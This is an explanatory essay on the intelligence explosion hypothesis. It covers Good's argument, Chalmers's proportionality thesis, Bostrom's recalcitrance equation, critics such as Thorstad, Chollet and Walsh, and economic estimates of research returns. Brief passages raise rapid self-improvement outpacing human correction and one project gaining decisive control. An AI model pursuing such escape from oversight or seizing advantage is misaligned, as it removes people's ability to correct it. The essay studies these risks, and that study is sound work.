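# The Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis and Its Standing Among AI Researchers

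## What is the intelligence explosion hypothesis?

The intelligence explosion hypothesis holds that machines better than humans at all intellectual work would design still better machines, so that machine intelligence would rise quickly and far beyond ours. The classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them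 how to keep it under control.

Good had worked on German naval ciphers at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing, and after the war the two worked together on early computers at Manchester. By 1965 he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Most of the paper concerns a theory of how groups of brain cells might carry meaning. Good thought this relevant because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. That guess has held up well, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He expected machines to design the later ones, and he declined to guess how those would work.

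In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in a step that Good passed over quickly. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any person. It will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than the best one people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each machine that follows. Critics dispute several of these steps. Even if they all hold, the argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and much of the confusion about the hypothesis comes from people making different assumptions about these.

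### The basic vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human ability across intellectual tasks. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, define superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. By Chalmers's rougher measure, a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

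Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems and to test research ideas. AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of people who research and develop AI, such as writing code and running experiments. Writers differ on how much of this work the systems must be able to do. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and asked them about systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to building the most capable models. They had loosened an earlier definition, which required systems to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Plenty of software could meet the looser definition without coming close to meeting the stricter one.

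Recursive self-improvement is AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term very broadly. He includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where they do none, and gains that accelerate as well as gains that quickly peter out. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used a narrower definition in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), under which a system qualifies only if it "gets better at getting better". The broad sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether an explosion follows.

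The hypothesis rests on a feedback loop, a process whose output is fed back as its input. A microphone held too close to its loudspeaker creates one. The microphone picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes it louder, and the loudspeaker plays it back into the microphone, until the hum becomes a howl. The howl stops growing when the amplifier reaches its maximum output. If the microphone is far enough away, each pass returns less sound than the last and the hum dies out. A loop in which AI improves AI could also grow or die out, and if it grew, it would presumably reach a limit too.

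Yampolskiy gives a software example of repeated self-improvement that runs out without causing an intelligence explosion. A program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster could also rewrite itself. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain.

### Versions that people confuse

Good gave no rate for his explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI itself, "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". This definition depends on the pace of progress, whereas Good's depends on machines becoming far more capable than any human. Progress could run at ten times its usual speed for a year and then stall short of superintelligence,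 which would meet the newer definition but leave Good's prediction unfulfilled. Decades of steady work could also produce superintelligence without any sudden acceleration. An advantage of the newer definition is that it could in principle be checked against data, though Chan and colleagues concede that a precise test is left to future work.

On their definition, improvement must accelerate to count as an explosion. They use an estimate that better software halves the compute needed to train a system of a given ability about every four and a half months, or four times in a year and a half. If the next four halvings also take a year and a half, progress is very fast but steady. In an explosion, the intervals between halvings would shrink. Even careful definitions can blur this distinction. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that each generation of AI would develop the next "faster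 and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But exponential growth is the steady case, in which every doubling takes equally long. If each generation brings at least as large a proportional gain as the last, and brings it sooner, growth is faster than exponential.

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which the designers of computers get faster without getting more intelligent. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the idea of a speed explosion in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the latest processors. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four, so in theory an endless series of doublings fits into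 four years. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says, but the early doublings could still happen. Ord makes a similar distinction about recent economic models, many of which track how much AI labour a given stock of computers can supply. He would call this a labour explosion, and thinks it may understate what would happen if the systems also grew more intelligent.

People use the word "singularity" for all of these ideas. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced it in 1983. Some people use it for any bewilderingly fast technological change, and others only for the mathematical case in which a quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. Chalmers uses it for Good's explosion, with or without the infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone working on the models believes the infinity would happen. A curve that heads for infinity can still describe part of a real process well, before some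 limit takes over.

Versions of the hypothesis also differ in whether AI improves hardware or software. In the hardware version, AI systems help to design better chips, and perhaps in time run the factories that make them, and the extra compute supports better AI. A mild form of this loop already exists, since engineers have long used better chips to run better chip-design tools. But the loop depends on manufacturing and construction, which take years. In the software version, AI systems find better algorithms, training data and code, and as Chan and colleagues point out, a company can put the improved system back to work on research almost immediately. A software intelligence explosion would need little or no growth in hardware, which is why it gets most of the attention in current work, although both loops could run together. Yampolskiy makes a related distinction between buying more memory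 of the same kind, which makes a system faster but no better at improving itself, and engineering a faster kind of memory, which is a form of recursive improvement.

Yampolskiy distinguishes direct self-improvement, in which a lone program edits its own code, from indirect improvement, in which, for instance, humans and AI systems work on the next system together. When he wrote, he knew of no working software that recursively improved itself in the direct sense. Current discussion is mostly about something closer to the indirect kind, in which a company's AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, until perhaps they do all of it.

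Chan and colleagues estimate how big such an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of researchers today. The estimate makes the large assumption that AI systems reach expert level at research while costing about as much to run as they do now. Still, this picture is very different from a lone program rewriting itself, and someone who finds that program far-fetched may accept the idea of a very large research department.

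People also have very different timescales in mind. For the step from a machine somewhat smarter than any human to a superintelligence, Chalmers offers "within decades" as the cautious reading and thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable; he notes that some would say days. Chan and colleagues give an illustration, based on quite uncertain inputs, in which AI progress becomes ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation. This is an explosion by their definition, but people would have many months to watch it build, so arguments against an overnight leap mostly don't apply to it.

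Speed also connects the hypothesis to catastrophic risk. Chan and colleagues argue that when years of advances arrive within months, developers and governments have less time to notice and correct failures before even more capable systems appear. Such speed could also turn a lead of a few months over rivals into a much wider gap in capability, which Ord thinks makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

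### The claim about who discusses it

People often pair the hypothesis with a second claim that mainly a small group of academics discusses such questions, while mainstream AI researchers do not. Mainstream researchers here are those who publish in the main AI conferences and journals or do AI research in universities and companies, whatever they think of superintelligence. The claim about who discusses these questions could be true or false regardless of what machines turn out to be able to do.

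Chalmers complained in 2010 that academic philosophers and AI researchers had shown little interest in the intelligence explosion. He found it discussed mostly outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organised by the independent Singularity Institute, and he listed a handful of academics as exceptions. If he was right, the group discussing the idea at that time was small and marginal, and most of its members were not academics.

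Unlike the hypothesis itself, the claim can be measured now. One way is to count publications and see who writes them and where they appear. Another is to look at research centres, conference workshops and paid posts. Surveys are a third source, but they show what researchers think once somebody raises the matter, and little about whether they would have raised it themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for example, presented researchers with the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. This wording is also much milder than Good's, since progress could speed up without leaving human intelligence far behind.

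When Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013, they kept "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" out of the questionnaire because those terms would have tied it to particular groups and opinions. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their decision suggests that using the existing terms marked a person as belonging to a camp at the time.

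Whether AI researchers discuss the intelligence explosion may well depend on the year. Good found it curious that people made his point "so seldom outside of science fiction". Nearly half a century later, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that such ideas had taken decades to pass through popular science magazines and reach serious philosophers. By contrast, the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest, included a workshop on recursive self-improvement in its 2026 programme. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural network research, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. None of this shows that researchers agree with the hypothesis, and Field and colleagues, who report the workshop, also report that many reject it.

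## Does the argument from smarter machines to an explosion hold up?

Good's argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to get.
5. So machine intelligence will rise quickly and leave human intelligence far behind.

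Good supplied everything here except step 4. The conclusion doesn't follow without that step, because a machine that beats people at design might make one modest improvement, then a smaller one, and then get stuck. "As easy" here means as easy for the machine that has just improved. The problems can get harder at every step, as long as the machines' ability to solve them grows at least as fast. Most of the dispute is about whether the difficulty or the ability grows faster.

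### Supplying the missing premise

Chalmers filled the gap with what he called the proportionality thesis: whenever intelligence rises by some proportion, skill at designing intelligent machines rises by at least the same proportion. Suppose people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent again, and the gains compound like interest. After 49 generations, the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine in the series is ever even 22% more intelligent than those people.

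Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He pointed out that the thesis needs to hold for only one type of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. As evidence that returns might hold up, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

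The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this example. It is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, since one inventor is very weak evidence for a claim about dozens of generations of machines.

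The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admits that a rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one, could turn explosive growth into ordinary growth. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises a deeper doubt about whether all intelligent beings fit on a single scale. Chalmers has a good answer, which is that the argument works for any ability that helps to produce more of itself, as programming might. If programming ability exploded, other abilities would rise with it only as far as they depend on it or on the systems it can create. This narrows the conclusion, since an explosion in programming ability needn't bring one in, say, political judgement.

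In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) treated the missing premise as a question about investment. His term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" refers to how much thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself.

He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. They doubled that slowly only because a small share of them came out late. If they had all come out immediately, with the same k, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the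 speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each round takes as well as how much each round returns.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. In a "fizzle", k is well below 1, perhaps because performance rises only with the logarithm of effort. If 1,000 units of work produce 3 units of improvement, reinvesting those 3 units raises the total to only about 3.001, and progress effectively stops. In "combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up an economy that already grows by reinvesting its discoveries. In an "explosion", k is far above 1 and each round of reinvestment is short.

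Yudkowsky's case for the explosion starts from human evolution, which produced large gains in ability without needing exponentially more natural selection for each one. Farming, science and computers then brought further gains, but people could not use any of them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. This difference between machines and people is a reason not to predict AI's future directly from the history of economic growth, but it doesn't establish the value of k. Yudkowsky calls his own summary of the evolutionary evidence incredibly oversimplified, and what was easy for natural selection may be hard for an engineer, or the reverse.

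The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered an equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose a system has 100 units of intelligence, does all its own design work, and supplies one unit of effort a year for each unit of intelligence. If recalcitrance is 10, it gains 100 ÷ 10 = 10 units a year to begin with. What happens next depends on how recalcitrance changes:

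| Recalcitrance | Yearly gain at 100 units | Yearly gain at 200 units | Yearly gain at 400 units | Time from 100 to 200 | Time from 200 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 7 years | 7 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 years | 20 years |
| Rises with the square of intelligence | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 15 years | 60 years |
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | 10 | 40 | 160 | 5 years | 2.5 years |

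With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. That would eventually produce a superintelligence, but possibly not soon. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Doublings get shorter only if recalcitrance falls or effort grows faster than intelligence, for instance because the system also runs more copies of itself. In the last row of the table, they shorten so quickly that intelligence would reach infinity after ten years if nothing intervened.

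In Bostrom's main model, recalcitrance falls, and Thorstad disputes his reason for this. Bostrom supposes that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law (the long-run doubling of transistors on a chip) plus better software, while human effort stays about the same. If the same effort produces twice the gain once capacity has doubled, each unit of capacity must have become half as hard to add. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since chip research needed about eighteen times as much of it by 2014 as in 1971. A machine with twice as many transistors also doesn't have twice the intelligence. Thorstad has the stronger argument. The equation is still a useful way to lay out the problem, but estimates of recalcitrance need evidence that Moore's law doesn't provide.

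### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad's own doubts are about how long fast growth could last. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that resources and physical laws limit growth. He adds that performance has risen much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains.

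Some of this last evidence depends on the choice of scale. Ratings in chess and Go typically use the Elo system, in which an extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale measures how much a better system contributes to designing the next one, which is what we want to know here.

World population shows the risk of extending a curve too far. It grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projections that Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

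Thorstad argues against the claim that machine intelligence will keep growing until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He doesn't claim that such growth is physically impossible, and he allows that falling research productivity may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Most of his paper is compatible with an acceleration that packs several years of progress into one and then fades, which the newer definition counts as an explosion.

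### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the widely used neural network software Keras, went further than Thorstad in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argues that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. He says human intelligence is specialised in being human, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long.

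Yudkowsky replies that most of those possible problems never come up, because the real world has patterns. He compares two rules for predicting a biased coin. The first always gives heads a 73% chance. The second starts by treating every bias as equally likely and updates on each flip, so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives heads about a 67% chance. The second rule does nearly as well on a 73% coin and much better on most others. It is more general in any sense that matters, though it too would fail in a world without patterns. The theorem therefore fails as an argument about AI, and the same argument would rule out humans being more capable than chimpanzees.

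Chollet has a stronger argument when he says that abilities grow out of an environment. A clever person 10,000 years ago had no books and few intellectual challenges, and people with exceptional IQs today don't solve problems in proportion to their IQs. It took a whole civilisation to develop AI, and he expects no single AI to do better alone. Yudkowsky answers that human brains are all very similar, so we can learn little from differences between people about what a different design could do. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human, despite the centuries of knowledge human players had built up.

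The example shows that a machine can sometimes do without a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. But Go has simple, fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games and determine with certainty who won each one. Testing a new way to train an AI system takes substantial computing time, and the result may be ambiguous. How much AI research resembles Go is an open question, and Chollet's objection still has some force where the resemblance is weak.

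His remaining argument is about science as a whole, which he regards as a self-improving system. He says physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics moves no faster now than in 1920. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, on the AI Podcast, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", but he expects it to run into bottlenecks because when one part of a system improves, another part holds it back.

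Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has progressed at a steady rate, but he blames bureaucracy and the need to educate each new human from scratch, neither of which would slow a machine that can copy its knowledge. He also notes that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks, because people find ways around them. If AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, he guesses, progress might be only fifty times faster because they would still have to wait for experiments. Chollet could accept the principle but dispute that figure. Their disagreement would then be about the size of the speedup, which neither has measured.

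### Limits, complexity and the human level

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. One of his arguments is that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, so faster hardware isn't the same as greater intelligence. That is true, but speeding up a system that can already do AI research would presumably bring its results sooner. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, which would let it do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day.

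Walsh also questions why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin showed people that they are less special than they thought, and he expects AI to do the same. The usual answer is that only humans can design new intelligence. Walsh objects that this assumes what it should prove, because people may be clever enough to build a superhuman machine that is not clever enough to start an explosion. He is right that nothing guarantees it would be. But Good's argument requires only some level of intelligence at which machines become good enough at designing machines, which need not be the human level. Chalmers notes that in principle it could even be below ours.

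Walsh thought one of his strongest points was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He observed that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but speech recognition systems had done nothing to improve deep learning. This was a fair description in 2016 but is now outdated. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, now designs new algorithms. The distinction still holds, because a system can program well without being good at judging what to try next.

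Walsh illustrates diminishing returns with a system whose every improvement is half the size of the last, so that it never more than doubles its intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as they do in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … This is correct, but the series grows extremely slowly, taking 31 terms to pass 4 and more than 12,000 to pass 10. If each term were a generation of AI, the system would improve forever, but too slowly to count as an explosion. Yampolskiy makes a stronger point in suggesting that better systems might also find bigger improvements, but this is again the premise that the argument is missing.

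Walsh's appeal to limits has a similar weakness. The speed of light and the laws of quantum mechanics constrain any machine, and intelligence may have other limits that nobody has discovered. But a limit prevents an explosion only if it is close to the human level, and Walsh says there is no reason to suppose that it is either close to that level or far above it. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the maximum. His view seems more plausible, given how far machines already exceed people in games such as Go.

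Some problems are also beyond any computer, however intelligent, and others take impossibly long to solve exactly. In 2012, the computer scientist Drew McDermott used such limits to object to Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that people would probably create human-level AI by an "extendible method", one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible in this sense, but machine learning probably is. McDermott replied that no extendible method exists if P ≠ NP, which means, roughly, that for some problems a computer can check an answer quickly but can't always find one quickly.

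Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon answered that McDermott had defined an extendible method far too strictly. His definition requires the program produced at each step to solve every problem in a certain class within a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. An explosion requires only that each system do better than the last on problems that matter, and an approximate answer is often enough. Engineers already use approximate answers to lay out computer chips, although finding the perfect layout is one of the hard problems McDermott had in mind.

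### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

The writer Eryk Salvaggio raised a more recent objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026). He asks what the "self" is when an AI system improves itself. Recent progress in coding and mathematics owes much to training on tasks whose answers a computer can check automatically. Success at these tasks doesn't show that a system can do the other work its own improvement would require, such as choosing a good question or noticing that an approach has failed. He compares a closed loop with no outside signal to microphone feedback, which gets louder without getting better.

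He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the researchers graded their work. The agents managed much of the engineering but did badly at the research, and they kept going with approaches that had plainly stopped working.

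The objection is strong against a model that learns only from its own output, but weaker against an automated laboratory, where experiments provide information the model didn't already have. AlphaGo Zero also improved without human examples, because it could use the rules of Go to determine who had won. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), humans still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. This counts as recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but full automation would mean replacing that human judgement, which the experiment suggests is harder to automate than coding.

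### One project or a whole economy?

Even people who accept that AI could greatly accelerate progress disagree about where the gains would go. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008, in blog posts that MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, with a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly take over most of the world's industries. Few investors would believe such a plan, and Hanson asks why they should believe it when the tools are AI systems. The closest real case he knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing,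 email and hypertext. Yet the team never became radically more productive than others, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and that competitors catch up because ideas leak.

Yudkowsky replies that the relevant comparison is the arrival of human brains, which did let one species take over. He attributes the difference to what he calls recursivity, or how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his team but didn't make its members more intelligent, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be changing the system that makes the improvements.

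Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the size of the change than their argument might suggest. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson had predicted a world economy that doubles every month to every year once machines can do human work, compared with every few decades today. Hanson pictures an extraordinary acceleration spread across many firms, while Yudkowsky pictures one that a single project could keep to itself. Engelbart's failure is decent evidence against a small team racing ahead on a few clever ideas. It is weaker evidence against a large company pulling ahead, because an automated research staff could produce many of the small insights internally, although the company's ideas could still leak.

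### Certain, possible or likely?

Good was wrong to call an explosion unquestionable, because gains could shrink with each generation, and none of the attempts to supply the missing premise rules this out. Bottlenecks alone could also prevent an explosion. So could a decision by people, or by the machines themselves, not to build the next system. Chalmers thought such a decision was the most likely obstacle.

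To show that an explosion is impossible, a critic would have to find a barrier that stops every kind of machine before it gets far beyond us. Chollet's denial of general intelligence and McDermott's argument from complexity would each establish such a barrier if they were sound, but both fail. A low ceiling on intelligence would also be such a barrier, but nobody has good evidence for one. Thorstad and Walsh, the more careful critics, argue only that an explosion is improbable.

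How probable an explosion is depends on facts that reasoning alone can't establish: how quickly improvements get harder as systems get better, how much of research can speed up, whether machines can learn to judge their own results, and how fast discoveries spread. People have started to estimate some of these. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

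## When would self-improvement speed up, and when would it fade?

Each improvement to an AI system tends to make the next one harder to find, but it also adds to the labour available for finding it. Economists have a standard way of weighing these effects against each other. In 1995 Charles Jones published a model of how research drives technology in a whole economy, and most recent work on the intelligence explosion applies a version of it to AI software:

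dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, and E is the amount of research labour. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures quality by how much compute the software saves. If a 2025 model needs a third of the training compute that a 2024 model needed for the same performance, software quality has tripled.

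The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is ½, doubling the number raises the speed by only 41%, because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) accounts for "fishing out", the tendency for ideas to get harder to find as a field advances. If β is 1, each doubling of quality halves the percentage growth that the same number of researchers can achieve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports fishing out in virtually every field studied.

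Suppose λ is ½ and β is 1. After quality doubles, growth falls to half its old rate, and to restore it a laboratory needs four times as many researchers, which is two doublings. In general, staff must double β/λ times for every doubling of quality, or growth slows down. The returns to research effort, r, is this ratio turned upside down:

r = λ/β

So r is the number of doublings of quality that one doubling of research effort can sustain. In the example it is ½.

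The best-known evidence on fishing out comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that covers computer chips, agriculture and drug development, among other things. Thorstad's figure that chip research needed about eighteen times as much effort by 2014 as in 1971, a little over four doublings, comes from this paper. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or roughly once every two years. Chip research got much harder, but each doubling of effort still sustained about five doublings in the number of transistors, an r of roughly 5.

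Fishing out on its own therefore doesn't show that a feedback loop must fade. But the chip figure isn't a good guide to AI, because denser chips don't do research themselves. Chan and colleagues also note that Bloom's group measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. If effort were measured by labour alone, r would be lower.

### What happens when AI does the research

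Better software enlarges an automated research staff but not a human one. If each copy of a system takes half as much compute to run, the same computers can run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues therefore make E proportional to A once AI does all the research. They need a further assumption for reductions in training compute, because more efficient training gives a developer a more capable system rather than more copies. They assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion here too, and they call this assumption potentially questionable.

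With E proportional to A, the percentage growth rate of software quality is a constant times A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates as the software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1. It is steady if r is exactly 1 and fades if r is below 1. This is because steady growth requires 1/r doublings of the workforce for each doubling of quality, and full automation supplies exactly one.

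The initial value of E could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming expert-level systems at today's running costs. They also assume that the developer devotes all the compute it uses for running models to research, leaving none for customers, and that a day of research takes about as many tokens as a day-long benchmark task. Systems that think for longer would need more tokens. The estimate covers only the number of workers, and how much faster a much larger staff would make progress depends on λ.

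### Estimates of r

Nobody has a fully automated laboratory to study, so researchers infer r from years when people did nearly all the work. If software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses round numbers for both rates. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the leading companies' staff and the compute available for their experiments, which puts r at about 1, the threshold.

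Ho and Whitfill made separate estimates for three subfields of AI. They took rates of software progress from earlier studies and used the number of papers published each year as a stand-in for research labour. (Chan and colleagues describe this as a count of authors, but Ho and Whitfill's appendix refers to papers.) They then applied Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and shifts weight towards those that fit the data.

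Their central values for r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, the interval is 0.38 to 2.71. When they replaced the paper counts with OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute, they found that effort had grown slightly faster than software quality, which puts r just below 1.

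*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate, 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It compares how quickly AI has become cheaper to run at a given level of performance with the growth of staff at frontier labs. The paper also lists an earlier estimate for computer chess, 0.83, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.12. All of these intervals except the one for language models include 1, so the data don't settle whether progress would speed up or fade.

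### Seventeen months, or seven years

Chan and colleagues work out what would happen if the central values were right. Averaging across the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They assume the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace.

λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes 1/1.31 of the time, or about 76% as long. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, which takes about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

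The chess value of r is 0.83, which gives a case with r below 1. If β stays at 1.01, λ is about 0.84 and λ − β is about −0.17, so each doubling takes about 12.5% longer than the one before. The table compares both cases with steady growth.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.2 months |
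| Ninth doubling | 16 days | 4.5 months | 11.6 months |
| Time for all nine | 17 months | 40 months | 68 months |
| Pace after nine doublings, compared with the start | 11 times | the same | about a third |

Software in the last column never stops improving. After nine doublings it is 512 times as good as at the start, as in the other columns, but those doublings take more than five and a half years, and the next one will take about a year.

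The 17-month figure is very sensitive to r. With Tadepalli's central value of 1.07 and the same β, progress still accelerates but takes about seven years to become ten times as fast. Current measurements cannot reliably distinguish 1.07 from 1.39.

The timing also depends on λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect, in which researchers duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that r, the ratio of λ to β, is more reliable than either value alone. But how quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, not their ratio. If both were half as large, r would still be 1.39, and progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

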